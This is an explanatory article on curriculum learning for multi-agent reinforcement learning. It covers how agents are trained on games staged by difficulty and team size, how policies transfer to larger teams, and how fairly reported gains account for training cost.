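# Curriculum learning for multi-agent AI: staging games by difficulty and group size, and what carries over between stages

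## What is a multi-agent curriculum, and why stage the games at all?

A multi-agent curriculum is a sequence of games that AI agents play or train on in order, usually from easy to hard, so that what they learn in the early games helps them in the last one. Often the games get harder because more players join. A team of simulated robots might learn to collect objects with two members, then with four, then with eight. A group of chatbots might play a two-person game about trust before a four-person game about sharing money. The idea comes from general machine learning, where researchers have sorted training material by difficulty since the early 1990s, following the example of schooling and animal training.

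### Agents, policies and stages

An agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the agent improves its policy by trial and error. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent observes the state of its environment and acts, the environment returns a new state and a reward (a number that scores the outcome), and a learning algorithm updates the policy. The agent's goal is to maximize the total reward over an episode (one complete play of the game), so a move that lowers the immediate reward may still be right. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several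 such agents in a shared environment.

A language-model agent is a large language model that receives the rules and history of a game as text and replies with its move. Its policy is in effect the model plus the prompt, so changing the prompt can change how it plays without any training. Developers can also train the model on games by reinforcement learning, which changes its weights.

A stage is one game setting in the curriculum. The last and hardest setting is the target game, which researchers use to judge the whole sequence. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, also allow branching curricula, where one task builds on several earlier ones, but a single line of tasks is by far the most common form. Their example is Quick Chess, a children's product that begins with pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king, and ends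 with the full game.

### Three games and their payoffs

Much of the work on cooperation uses a few small games from game theory. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) gives exact rules for three of them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always scores more than cooperating (5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), yet two players who both defect get less than if they had both cooperated. In the four-player version, each player faces all three others in this way and adds up the points.

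In the four-player stag hunt, everyone gets 10 points if all four hunt stag. If anyone hunts hare, the stag escapes. Hare hunters then get 3 points and stag hunters get nothing. A player who is sure the others will hunt stag does best by joining them, but a player may be unsure. Suppose a player thinks each of the other three will independently hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then earns 10p³ points on average, which is more than the 3 points for hunting hare only if p is above about 0.67. With a single partner, p would only need to be above 0.3.

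The public goods game gives each of four players 20 tokens. Player i puts c_i of them into a common pot, the pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and all four share it equally. The payoff to player i is

(20 − c_i) + (1.6 / 4) × (c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).

Each token a player puts in the pot returns only 0.4 to that player, but 1.6 to the group. Madmoun and Lahlou's target game adds a punishment phase, in which a player can spend one token to take three from another player.

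| Game | Everyone cooperates | Everyone defects | The only defector gets | The only cooperator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, two players | 3 each | 1 each | 5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt, four players | 10 each | 3 each | 3 | 0 |
| Public goods, four players, all 20 tokens or none | 32 each | 20 each | 44 | 8 |

Researchers define "social dilemma" differently. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) applies the term to any two-player game in which mutual cooperation beats the alternatives and players have at least one reason to defect, either greed (exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating) or fear (mutual defection is better than being exploited). The prisoner's dilemma has both reasons and the stag hunt has only fear, so both games qualify. Madmoun and Lahlou call the stag hunt a coordination game and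 reserve "social dilemma" for games with free-riding. The narrower definition is more useful for curricula, because trust between players can remove fear but not greed.

Many multi-agent experiments involve neither problem. In a shared-reward game, all members of a team receive the same reward, so no one can gain at the others' expense. The agents then carry mostly skills from stage to stage, such as how to move, whom to follow and when to split up. In a social dilemma, they may also carry over habits and expectations about other players. These can do harm in a later game even if they were correct in the earlier one, as when an agent learns to defect in a short prisoner's dilemma. It is also less obvious how to measure success in a social dilemma. When one player free-rides on three full contributors in the public goods game, that player's payoff rises from 32 to 44, while the group's total,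 which is all a team reward would reflect, falls from 128 to 116.

### Why more agents make learning harder

If each agent has five possible actions, three agents have 125 joint actions and ten agents have 5¹⁰, about 9.8 million. In general, N agents with k actions each have k^N joint actions. Carmona and Laurière (2026) note in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that a table with one entry for every state and joint action grows at the same rate. A neural network avoids storing this table, but the agents may still need to play a great deal to find the combinations that work. The count overstates the problem in games where agents are interchangeable and each responds only to the crowd as a whole. A statistical summary of the crowd can then stand in for its members, which is the approach Carmona and Laurière develop.

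The other agents also keep changing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this in one equation. From the point of view of agent i, the probability that its action a_i leads from state s to state s′ is

P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i) × Π π_j(a_j | o_j),

where a_−i stands for the actions of all the others, the sum runs over everything they might do, and the product gives the probability that their policies π_j produce those actions from their observations o_j. The rules of the game, P, stay fixed. The policies do not, because the others are learning as well. An action that paid off early in training may therefore fail later in exactly the same state. The technical name is non-stationarity, and it undercuts the standard guarantees for single-agent learning, which assume an environment that holds still.

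Assigning credit also gets harder as a team grows, because each extra member is another possible cause of the shared result. If three drones together improve a wireless network and the team receives one reward, it is unclear from that reward which drone should do more of what it just did. Two of them may have crowded around the same busy spot while another area had no coverage, and the reward alone would not show this.

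Starting with a small group eases all of these difficulties, which is the main argument for staging by group size. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), for example, two agents first learn to retrieve pellets together. New agents then join one at a time and learn from scratch while the earlier agents' policies stay frozen, so only one policy changes at a time. The drawback is that the earlier agents cannot adjust to the new ones.

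### What changes between stages, and what carries over

Besides the number of players, a designer can vary the payoffs, the number of rounds, the opponents and the sparsity of the reward (how rarely the agent gets feedback). More rounds give players more chances to respond to a defection. Narvekar and colleagues describe a method by Bansal and others that varies both opponents and sparsity. Agents at first earn frequent rewards for exploring, which gradually fade until only the competitive result counts. They also sometimes face older versions of their opponent, so that it does not get too far ahead of them.

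These settings are hard to vary one at a time. If a public goods game grows from four players to ten and the multiplier stays at 1.6, a player's return on each token they contribute drops from 0.4 to 0.16. Cooperation could then fall because the group is larger or because players have a stronger incentive to free-ride.

Learning carries over between stages in two ways. One is through the network's weights, which become the starting point for the next stage, sometimes together with stored experience from earlier play. This works directly only if the network's inputs and outputs match across stages. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that transfer methods often assume this match, and a change in group size can easily break it, since a network with inputs for two teammates has none for a third.

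The other channel is text. In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, a separate language model read the record of each finished game and wrote a short strategic lesson, which was added to the agents' prompts for the following stages. The playing models' weights never changed. Researchers can read such a lesson, edit it or replace it with a bland one, so they can find the cause of a good or bad result more easily than they could among millions of weights. But a lesson can also be far more general than the game supports.

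### How to tell whether a curriculum helped

The usual test compares two learners on the target game, one that has been through the curriculum and one that starts from scratch. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe the standard measures and their weaknesses. Jumpstart is the difference in performance before any training on the target game, so it doesn't measure how well the agent learns afterwards. Time to threshold is how long the agent takes to reach a chosen score, and it depends on which score is chosen. Final performance compares the levels at which the two learners settle, though it can be hard to tell whether a learner has settled.

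Zero-shot performance is the score in a new setting before any further training there. It is measured at the same point as the head start, but it is an absolute score rather than a difference between scores, so a respectable zero-shot score may mean only that the game is easy. Hu and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether a success was zero-shot or needed fine-tuning or full retraining, since papers on "generalization" often leave this unclear.

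Training on earlier stages can leave an agent worse off than starting from scratch, which is called negative transfer. Madmoun and Lahlou report a case in which the full curriculum lowered payoffs in the target game by 27.4%.

Claims for curricula most often need checking on how they count training time. Imagine an agent that trains for 3 million steps on early stages and then needs 2 million on the target game, while a fresh learner reaches the same score in 4 million. The curriculum halves the training time on the target game but makes the total a quarter longer. Taylor and Stone accept both ways of counting, for different purposes. Time on the target game is the right measure if the early skills already exist, but the total matters if somebody builds the early stages for the sake of the target game. A multi-agent curriculum is nearly always the second case, so the fair comparison is with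 the same total amount of training on the target game alone. Evaluations of most of the methods in their survey left out the time spent on earlier tasks.

To compare training methods on equal resources, researchers also have to choose a unit. A step with two agents usually takes less computing than a step with ten, so a curriculum can take many steps but little processor time. Narvekar and colleagues observe that researchers rarely count the hours people spend designing the stages.

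### From graded sentences to graded games

Histories of curriculum learning usually start with Elman (1993), *Learning and development in neural networks*. Elman trained a small network to predict each next word in sentences from an artificial language. The network failed when it was trained on the full language from the start. Elman then divided the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each, beginning with only simple sentences and raising the share of complex ones by a quarter each phase until all were complex. This time the network learned the grammar and could handle new sentences. It also succeeded when Elman used the full language from the start but limited the network's memory to a few words at first.

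Researchers have disputed easy-first training almost from the beginning. Elman already knew of problems where a network must "start big", because a small sample leads it to the wrong generalisation. *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* later reported that such networks could learn language-like material without simplified input, and that holding back the complex examples often hindered learning.

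*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio et al., 2009) named the method and defined it formally. Let P(z) be the distribution of training examples z in the target task. At step λ, which rises from 0 to 1, the learner draws examples from a distribution Q_λ(z) proportional to W_λ(z)P(z). The weight W_λ(z) starts high for easy examples and low for hard ones, never falls, and equals 1 for every example at the end. The variety of the examples, measured by the entropy of Q_λ, must increase as λ rises.

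In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general. It did best when the easy shapes took up half of the maximum training time. Because this network had seen more examples than the one it was compared with, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together. That network did significantly worse, so the order of the examples is a likelier explanation for the improvement than their number.

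The definition fits games only loosely. A square is a rectangle, so the easy shapes remain part of the final task, but a two-player prisoner's dilemma is not part of a ten-player public goods game. A curriculum of games therefore depends on transfer between different tasks. Narvekar and colleagues list transfer as one of the three components of a curriculum, along with creating the tasks and ordering them. They say that cooperative teams can naturally start with few agents and add more. People usually set that schedule by hand.

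Some of the best-known results in the field come from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. This creates a curriculum without anyone designing it, because the opponents improve as the agent does. Narvekar and colleagues count the backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo as examples. Self-play was not enough for the video game StarCraft, so AlphaStar's developers built a league that included agents trained to exploit the main agent's weaknesses. Unlike a designed curriculum, where somebody changes the game between stages, self-play keeps the same rules and usually the same number of players, and only the opponents get harder. An agent can therefore become very strong without ever playing in a larger group.

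## How is what a small team learned carried into a larger one?

A neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, and adding players to a game usually adds inputs. Suppose each agent receives four numbers about every teammate, two for position, one for health and one for type. That makes 16 numbers in a team of five and 36 in a team of ten. The first layer of the network multiplies each input by its own set of weights, so a network built for 16 inputs has no weights for the other 20. The number of outputs can change too. In the usual StarCraft II test battles, an agent attacks by picking an enemy from a numbered list, which is longer in a bigger battle.

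### Fitting more teammates into one network

The simplest remedy is padding, in which the designer builds the network for the largest team it will ever join and fills the empty places with zeros. The designer must therefore know the maximum team size in advance. Padding also leaves some weights untrained, because ordinary training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and the padded inputs are always zero. If the network has trained with only five teammates, it handles a sixth with weights that are still random, however much it has learned about the first five.

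Designers can also keep each agent's observation at a constant size. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), each drone receives information about only a fixed number of its nearest teammates, so its input stays the same size in a larger fleet. In *Post-Training Policy Replication*, Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) started from a system that gave each agent a small grid map for every team member, plus one for obstacles and one for objects, or N + 2 maps for N agents. They merged the agents' maps into one, which leaves three maps for a team of any size. An agent can no longer tell its teammates apart, but with four agents the old and new versions learned almost equally well.

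Pooling is more general. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *From Few to More*, used it in a design called the Dynamic Agent-number Network (DyAN), a simple graph neural network in which the other agents are the neighbours of the agent that is choosing. The same small set of layers turns what agent i observes about each other agent j into a list of numbers, h_ij. The network then combines these lists entry by entry:

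h_i = AGGREGATE({h_ij : j ≠ i}),

where AGGREGATE is the maximum, the mean or the sum. Say three teammates produce the lists (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The sum is (2, 3), the mean is about (0.67, 1) and the maximum is (1, 2). Each result has two entries, and it would still have two with thirty teammates. Because every teammate goes through the same layers, whatever the network has learned about one applies to a newcomer at once.

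If three more teammates arrive with the same lists, the sum doubles to (4, 6), while the mean and the maximum stay the same. Only the sum reflects the team's growth, but for a large team it can be far bigger than any number the later layers received in training.

Attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which the weights depend on the situation. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, build on the standard version. For agent i it is

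output_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j, with α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d).

Here the query q_i comes from the agent's own situation, while the key k_j and value v_j come from teammate j. Each key has d entries. The better a teammate's key matches the query, the more weight that teammate's value gets.

If two teammates have scores q · k / √d of 1.1 and 0, the exponentials are about 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With values of (4, 0) and (0, 8), the output is (3, 2). If a third teammate joins with score 0 and value (5, 5), the weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the output changes to (3.4, 2.6), which still has two components.

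Attention weights always add up to 1, so duplicating every teammate leaves the output of plain attention unchanged, as it does with the mean. If the number of teammates matters, the designer has to supply it in some other way. Treating teammates alike also causes problems in mixed teams, where a ground robot and a drone have different sensors and actions. In *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination*, Seraj, Paleja and colleagues (2026) therefore group the robots into classes and learn one policy per class, with attention handling the messages between them. The number of robots in each class can then vary.

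### Experience, imitation or weights

An input of constant size makes transfer possible, but the designer still has to decide what to transfer. Wang and colleagues compared three options. Most of their agents learn Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after taking each action.

**Reusing experience.** While an agent trains, it stores its moves in a replay buffer. Each entry records the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Wang and colleagues kept the buffers from all earlier stages. At stage k, each training step draws b moves from every buffer, old and new, and reduces

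Loss = Σ_i Σ_j [r + γ max_a′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]²,

where i runs over the k stages and j over the b moves from each. In words, the network compares its estimate for a move with the reward that followed plus the value of the best next action, and training shrinks the squared gap. The discount γ, 0.99 in the StarCraft II runs, makes later rewards count slightly less. Old states have fewer entries than new ones, so Wang and colleagues padded them with zeros. By the third stage, two-thirds of the moves in every training step come from smaller games, which is a lot of practice at something other than the task at hand.

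**Distillation.** Here the new network learns partly by imitating the old ones. The total loss is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss plus a penalty for disagreeing with earlier policies:

Loss = L_RL + Σ_i KL(π_i ‖ π_k), for all earlier stages i < k.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For an old policy p and a new policy q, it is the sum over actions of p ln(p/q), and it equals zero only when the two policies agree. If the old policy attacks with probability 0.8 and retreats with probability 0.2, and the new one gives each action probability 0.5, the penalty is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. For agents that learn Q-values, Wang and colleagues convert the values into probabilities, using a "temperature" setting that controls how sharply the old network's highest-valued action stands out. Distillation works with more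 learning algorithms than buffer reuse does because it needs no stored experience, but the penalty pulls the new policy towards small-team behaviour even where a large team should act differently.

**Reloading the weights.** Ordinary training simply continues from the old network, with no extra loss. Only this mechanism needs a network like DyAN.

### From 5 to 15 units, and from 10 to 50 soldiers

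Wang and colleagues first tested the three mechanisms in StarCraft II, where a group of units called Immortals fought an equal group controlled by the game's built-in AI. The curriculum went from 5 units a side to 10 and then 15. To keep the list of actions the same length at each stage, they had agents attack a square of the battlefield instead of a numbered enemy, which made coordination harder.

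They trained the agents with two methods, independent Q-learning (IQL) and value-decomposition networks (VDN). In IQL, each agent learns its own Q-values and treats the others as part of the environment. VDN trains the agents' Q-values together so that their sum predicts the team's reward. Each stage lasted 1.5 million steps, except that the last two lasted 3 million each for IQL.

With 10 units a side, all three mechanisms beat learning from scratch. Reloading the weights did best with both 10 and 15 units. IQL from scratch never won the 15-unit battle. IQL's curriculum took 7.5 million steps in total, so Wang and colleagues also gave a fresh IQL learner 7.5 million steps, and its win rate was still zero. This is the most important comparison for a curriculum, but it may have changed the architecture as well as the training sequence, because they call the fresh learner "vanilla" IQL, the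 word they use elsewhere for a network without pooling.

VDN did better than IQL throughout and showed the same pattern. On entering the 15-unit battle, VDN teams with reloaded weights also earned more reward than fresh teams from the beginning. The win rate does not reflect this head start, because a team that kills ten enemies and then loses earns reward but no win.

The second test used MAgent, a simulated battlefield for large armies. The curriculum had five stages, growing from 10 soldiers a side to 50 in steps of 10, and each new stage started with the weights from the previous one. This table gives the average results in the final battle of 50 against 50. "Max", "mean" and "sum" are the pooling operations. PPO, A2C and ACER are methods that adjust a policy directly, and ACER also trains on stored experience.

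| Method and pooling | Survivors, curriculum | Survivors, from scratch | Kills, curriculum | Kills, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, max | 20.35 | 0.54 | 50 | 31.83 |
| IQL, sum | 10.52 | 0.05 | 49.34 | 26.01 |
| IQL, mean | 2.33 | 0 | 43.58 | 5.37 |
| A2C, max | 16.5 | 3.65 | 47.71 | 36.4 |
| PPO, sum | 1.48 | 0 | 38.25 | 1.06 |
| ACER, mean | 0 | 0 | 12.62 | 4.84 |

The curriculum raised the kill count for every method and every kind of pooling, but the gains varied widely. IQL with max pooling went from losing nearly its whole army to destroying the enemy's army every time. A2C with max pooling already killed 36 enemies without a curriculum, and ACER still did poorly with one. Wang and colleagues attribute ACER's poor result to its use of old experience, which goes out of date as the other agents change. This can't fully explain the result, because IQL also learns from old experience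 and did best.

These comparisons hold the network constant, which the StarCraft II check may not, but they may not hold the amount of training constant. The four early stages took 14,250 steps, more than the 10,000 spent on the final battle, and Wang and colleagues do not state whether the fresh learners were given extra steps to match. Part of the gain may therefore come from longer training.

Wang and colleagues argue that reloading worked best in StarCraft II because DyAN learns to give similar situations similar internal descriptions, whatever the size of the battle, so the old weights remain meaningful. To check, they fed DyAN observations from battles with 3, 4 and 5 agents a side and plotted the pooled output. With sum pooling, observations with the same number of visible teammates landed close together, even when from different battles. Max and mean pooling separated the observations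 less cleanly, and sum pooling also gave the highest win rates.

In MAgent, max pooling was better than sum pooling for IQL and A2C, possibly because MAgent's observations already include the number of teammates and enemies, so the pooling operation doesn't need to preserve that number. Another, simpler reason for reloading's success may be that a network with reloaded weights can fight from its first step, whereas networks trained with the other two mechanisms start from random weights and have to relearn the old skills.

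### Freezing the veterans

Reloading lets every agent keep learning in the larger game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* instead freezes trained agents in its pellet-collecting task and adds new ones one at a time. Each new agent learns from scratch, so it benefits only from joining a team that already works and whose behavior no longer changes. The input problem doesn't arise, because each agent observes its own state and the cells around it, including "virtual pheromones", marks that record what other agents recently did there.

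The robots fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel, where they easily block one another. Four robots trained with the curriculum delivered 115 pellets per episode, and eight delivered 110. The best of six standard methods delivered 99 with three robots but only 35 with eight. The curriculum therefore prevented the sharp drop seen with the other methods, but the last four robots added nothing to the total. Some had learned to stay idle and keep out of the way, and the work was shared less equally than in teams trained with pheromones alone. Freezing may partly explain this, since only the newcomer can adapt.

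The standard methods did not use pheromones, so the eight-agent result does not isolate the effect of the curriculum. In a smaller comparison that does isolate it, teams with pheromones but no curriculum worked well with three or four agents but still got stuck in the tunnel with five. Adding the curriculum fixed this. However, each newcomer needs a separate training run, so a very large team would take a very long time to train.

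Abboud and Gal (2026), in *MATES*, freeze the individual skill and train only the part that deals with other agents. A single agent first learns the task alone, for instance finding its way through a maze. Its policy then stays fixed, and a small network called an adapter is placed in front of it. The adapter takes the agent's usual observation o_i together with information about its neighbours, N_i, and produces an altered observation:

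õ_i = C(o_i, N_i).

The frozen policy acts on õ_i as it would if there were no other agents. If a neighbour blocks a corridor, the adapter could in principle make the corridor look like a wall in õ_i, and the frozen policy would go round it.

The trainable part has 3.5 to 7.3% as many parameters as a full network. Abboud and Gal write in their abstract that the method consistently outperformed training from scratch, but in their results they call the two competitive. Adapters trained with 8 or 64 agents, depending on the task, also kept working in larger teams without more training. The solo policy without an adapter fell further behind as teams grew, and an adapter in front of a frozen random network did much worse, so the method needs both the adapter and the solo policy. It only suits tasks that one agent can practise alone, which rules out the stag hunt.

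### What newer systems carry over

Reloading has lasted better than the other two mechanisms from 2019, though later work usually replaces DyAN's pooling with attention or a constant-size observation. Seraj and colleagues (2024) moved a policy from a small mixed robot team to a larger one and report a 389.51% improvement in sample efficiency. Distillation is still used, but in a different role. In *PC3D* (2026), the teacher is a centralised network with information about the team, and each agent learns to reconstruct the teacher's signal from its own local history. The training stages use increasingly varied team line-ups.

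Takahagi and colleagues give enough detail to count all the training episodes, including those used to train the original team. Their agents collect objects on a grid while following instructions about which region to work in. They trained four agents for 30,000 episodes, then copied the weights of the best policy into every member of a five-agent team. After 5,000 episodes of further training, this team slightly outscored one trained from scratch for 50,000. They base their reported saving of up to 90% on this comparison, but the saving is 30% if the original 30,000 episodes are included. A three-agent team did better with 3,000 episodes of further training than with 10,000 from scratch, but its total of 33,000 episodes is more than three times as many.

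The same data allow a fairer comparison after 20,000 further episodes, when the five-agent team had used 50,000 in total, as many as the fresh team. Its reward was then 10.9% higher (161.4 against 145.6). This is good evidence that the smaller stage was worth the episodes it used, although 20,000 was also the best of the four checkpoints. By 50,000 further episodes the reward had dropped to 150.0, which Takahagi and colleagues attribute to possible overfitting.

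Other researchers train on several team sizes at once. In *TeamHOI*, Lionar and Lee (2026) ran parallel simulations with different numbers of humanoid robots carrying a table. The policy uses attention over a short description of each teammate. It succeeded in 99.1% of trials with two robots, 99.2% with four and 97.5% with eight. A comparison policy trained only in pairs fell from 97.5% with two robots to 10.1% with eight. That policy also received no information about its teammates, so the variety of team sizes in training is only one possible explanation for the difference. In *STAIRS-Former* (2026), one network similarly trains on recorded StarCraft battles with different numbers of units, then plays battles that were not in its training data.

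A network that can run with a larger team may still play badly in it. Patil and colleagues trained two players on a game with three actions, in which players score only if they all choose different ones. They then added a third player without further training. The success rate was zero, while choosing at random would have given 22%. Two players need only two of the three actions, but if three players use only those two, at least two of them must choose the same one.

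The example also shows a risk of copying one set of weights into every agent, which is that agents with identical observations make identical choices. Patil and colleagues avoid this by having each agent draw a random number at every step and ignore teammates with lower numbers, which gives the copies different roles. In a simplified StarCraft, their policy trained with five units a side won 49.7% of battles with eight a side, with no further training. Without the random ranking, it won none. In the original five-a-side battles, however, the ranking lowered the win rate from 100% to 83.2%.

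How well a policy works with more agents seems to depend on whether each agent's surroundings still resemble those in training. They do if the map grows with the team and the density stays the same, but not if the map becomes packed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026), a policy trained with at most 140 agents beat the methods it was compared with when it steered 16,000 agents on a map of 256 by 256 cells. But its performance dropped abruptly once a map became extremely crowded, because too many agents competed for the same cells.

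How well a policy transfers also depends on whether the group grows or shrinks. *Multi-agent rendezvous in fluid flows via reinforcement learning* (2026) reports tests with groups of two to four agents that had to meet in a moving fluid. Policies transferred better from a larger group to a smaller one than from a smaller group to a larger one. A curriculum that adds agents always goes in the less favourable direction, which is a good reason to keep training at each stage.

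### Who sets the schedule

In most of this work, people chose the stages. Wang and colleagues designed both of their curricula by hand and found that the results depended critically on design choices such as how long to train at each size and which saved network to reload. *AC-MASAC* (2026), a method for drone swarms with leaders and followers, uses a predefined list of tasks that never reduces the number of followers or obstacles. The swarm moves to the next task when its recent results pass thresholds fixed in advance. The leader's policy carries over in full because the leader's goal stays the same.

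Automatic schedules add a second thing to learn. *Curriculum Imitation Learning of Distributed Multi-Robot Policies* (2025) uses a predefined schedule instead, to keep all the complexity of training in the robots' policy.

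## Do agents that do well in small teams do well in larger ones?

Three robots collecting food can each head for the nearest piece and rarely meet, but twenty-four robots doing the same keep colliding. A policy that works well in a small team may therefore be a poor starting point for a large one. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020) designed a training method to address this problem in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that ordinary training rewards agents only for doing well at their current team size, so the best agents in one stage may not adapt best to the next. Their method carries several candidate teams forward and chooses among them after each increase in size.

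### Pairing, training and selecting

The Evolutionary Population Curriculum (EPC) trains agents with MADDPG, an existing algorithm. Each agent has its own policy and its own critic, a second network that estimates future reward. During training, the critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents. After training, the agents need only their policies. Both networks use attention, so they accept any number of agents.

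Long and colleagues first describe a curriculum without selection. They train a small team until it stops improving, copy every agent once, and train the doubled team. The two copies of an agent start identical but have separate weights and can develop different behaviour.

EPC instead keeps K sets of agents for each role, where a role is a group with the same actions and rewards, such as wolves or sheep. To double the team, it joins each set either to itself or to another set of the same role. That gives K(K + 1)/2 larger sets per role. It then combines these across roles, so with Ω roles there are

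(K(K + 1)/2)^Ω

possible games. Suppose K = 2, with wolf sets A and B and sheep sets C and D. The larger wolf sets are AA, AB and BB, and the larger sheep sets are CC, CD and DD, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 games. EPC trains all nine separately, which produces nine trained wolf sets and nine trained sheep sets. Each set then plays against randomly chosen sets of the other role, and the two wolf sets and two sheep sets with the highest average reward go on to the next stage. Random opponents make it harder for a set to score well just because it trained alongside a weak one.

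The number of games grows quickly with K. Two roles with K = 3 would require 36 games, so the method also allows training only a random sample of them. Long and colleagues used K = 2 for their two-role games. For a game with one role they used K = 3, which gives six combinations.

EPC only partly solves the problem it was designed for. It selects sets by their reward at the current size, so the sheep that go on to a flock of 24 are those that did best in a flock of 12. Still, it has the advantage of keeping a runner-up, and every set it selects after the first stage has already coped with at least one doubling. A direct test of the original claim would rank the sets at one size and check whether the ranking changed after the next doubling, but Long and colleagues report only how well the whole method performs.

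### Results with up to 40 agents

The EPC experiments used three simulated games. In Grassland, sheep gain 2 points for eating grass and lose 5 if a wolf eats them, while a wolf gains 5 for each sheep it eats. Every animal keeps its own reward. The curriculum starts with 3 sheep and 2 wolves and doubles both numbers three times, to 24 and 16. In Adversarial Battle, two equal teams compete for resources and can kill opponents by ganging up on them. The teams grow from 4 to 8 to 16 agents a side. Food Collection has one cooperative team, which grows from 3 to 24 agents, and as many food locations as agents. With N agents, each occupied location earns the team 6/N points per time step, and collisions lose the team points.

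The table shows results at the largest sizes. The mean-field method gives each critic the average action of nearby agents. The first three methods train from scratch at the final size.

| Measure at the largest size | Mean-field | MADDPG | MADDPG with attention | Plain curriculum | EPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grassland, sheep reward | −118.6 | −119.1 | −111.1 | −70.2 | −44.1 |
| Grassland, wolf reward | 18.3 | 14.5 | 32.9 | 47.6 | 61.4 |
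| Adversarial Battle, team reward | −35.6 | −46.6 | 28.8 | 109.4 | 189.7 |
| Food Collection, team reward | 7.8 | 10.3 | 33.4 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| Food Collection, locations covered | 7.7% | 9.5% | 26.9% | 55.6% | 56.8% |

EPC's sheep received a raw reward of −44, compared with −111 for the best sheep trained without a curriculum, which used MADDPG with attention. These rewards appear to be totals for the flock, since 24 sheep losing 5 points each would make −120. If so, the flocks trained from scratch lost nearly all their sheep, while EPC's flock did far better but still lost more points than it gained. Long and colleagues write that EPC's sheep received ten times the reward, but this is true only of their rescaled scores, which set the worst method to 0 and the best to 1. On that scale, EPC gets 1 and MADDPG with attention gets about 0.11.

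The fairest evidence for growing a team in stages is the comparison between the plain curriculum and MADDPG with attention, because both use the same network. Long and colleagues also gave the methods trained from scratch as many episodes as the curriculum used over all its stages. In Grassland this seems to mean 250,000 episodes, of which the curriculum used 100,000 at the smallest size and 50,000 at each of the other three. The methods trained from scratch used all their episodes with 40 agents and still did worse. In Food Collection, the plain curriculum covered twice as many locations as MADDPG with attention.

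EPC's lead over the plain curriculum is harder to interpret because EPC trains many teams in parallel. In Grassland it trained two sets of teams for 100,000 episodes each, then ran nine games for 50,000 episodes apiece in each of three stages. That makes 1.55 million episodes, about six times the 250,000 that the other methods apparently received. Long and colleagues point out that running the games in parallel adds little to the total training time, but it still takes more computing power. A fair comparison would be to run the plain curriculum six times and keep the best run, which they did not try.

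Results from the smallest game suggest that choosing among several runs accounts for some of the gain. Teams have not yet grown at that point, so EPC only keeps the better of two ordinary training runs. Its sheep still scored 8.4, compared with 2.7 for the single run used as the first stage of the plain curriculum.

EPC's scores also varied much less than the plain curriculum's over three random seeds (repeat runs with different random starting conditions). This doesn't necessarily mean EPC is more stable, because picking the best of several runs reduces variation anyway. If run scores follow a bell curve, the best of nine varies about 40% less than a single run and averages about 1.5 standard deviations higher.

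Long and colleagues' main results for the two competitive games could also favour EPC, because each method's agents played against EPC's agents, and EPC's wolves and sheep may have adapted to one another. Their appendix largely settles this concern by reporting every pairing of methods at the largest size. EPC's sheep did best against all five kinds of wolves. Against the plain curriculum's wolves, for example, they scored −27.3, while the plain curriculum's sheep scored −49.5. In Adversarial Battle, EPC also did better than the other methods against every opponent.

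EPC did not always beat the plain curriculum. In another test, on an older predator-prey game with 12 agents on one side and 8 on the other, the plain curriculum's predators slightly outscored EPC's against two of the five kinds of prey (521.5 to 519.3 and 303.9 to 299.5). In Food Collection, which has no opponents, selection raised coverage by only about one percentage point. The difference in reward was larger, perhaps because EPC's agents collided less.

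EPC's agents trained at each team size in turn, from smallest to largest, but still did worse in large teams than in small ones. Their coverage in Food Collection fell from 72% with 3 agents to 55% with 12, and was 57% with 24. Coverage for MADDPG with attention fell further, from 66% to 27%, so the curriculum prevented most of the decline.

### Adding members without more training

A harder test is to enlarge a trained team and have it play without further training. Long and colleagues did this by copying each agent trained at the largest size, which gave 48 sheep and 32 wolves in Grassland. EPC's agents did much better than those trained with the plain curriculum or from scratch. But the scores are again rescaled between the worst and best method, so they show which method did best after the doubling but not how much performance any method lost.

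Takahagi and colleagues tested a smaller step, from four agents to five. They took policies from their four-agent object-collecting team and built five-agent teams in which every member used the same policy, without further training. These teams earned an average of 140.3 points per episode, 3.6% less than a team of five that had trained together for 50,000 episodes, and collected 2.8% fewer objects.

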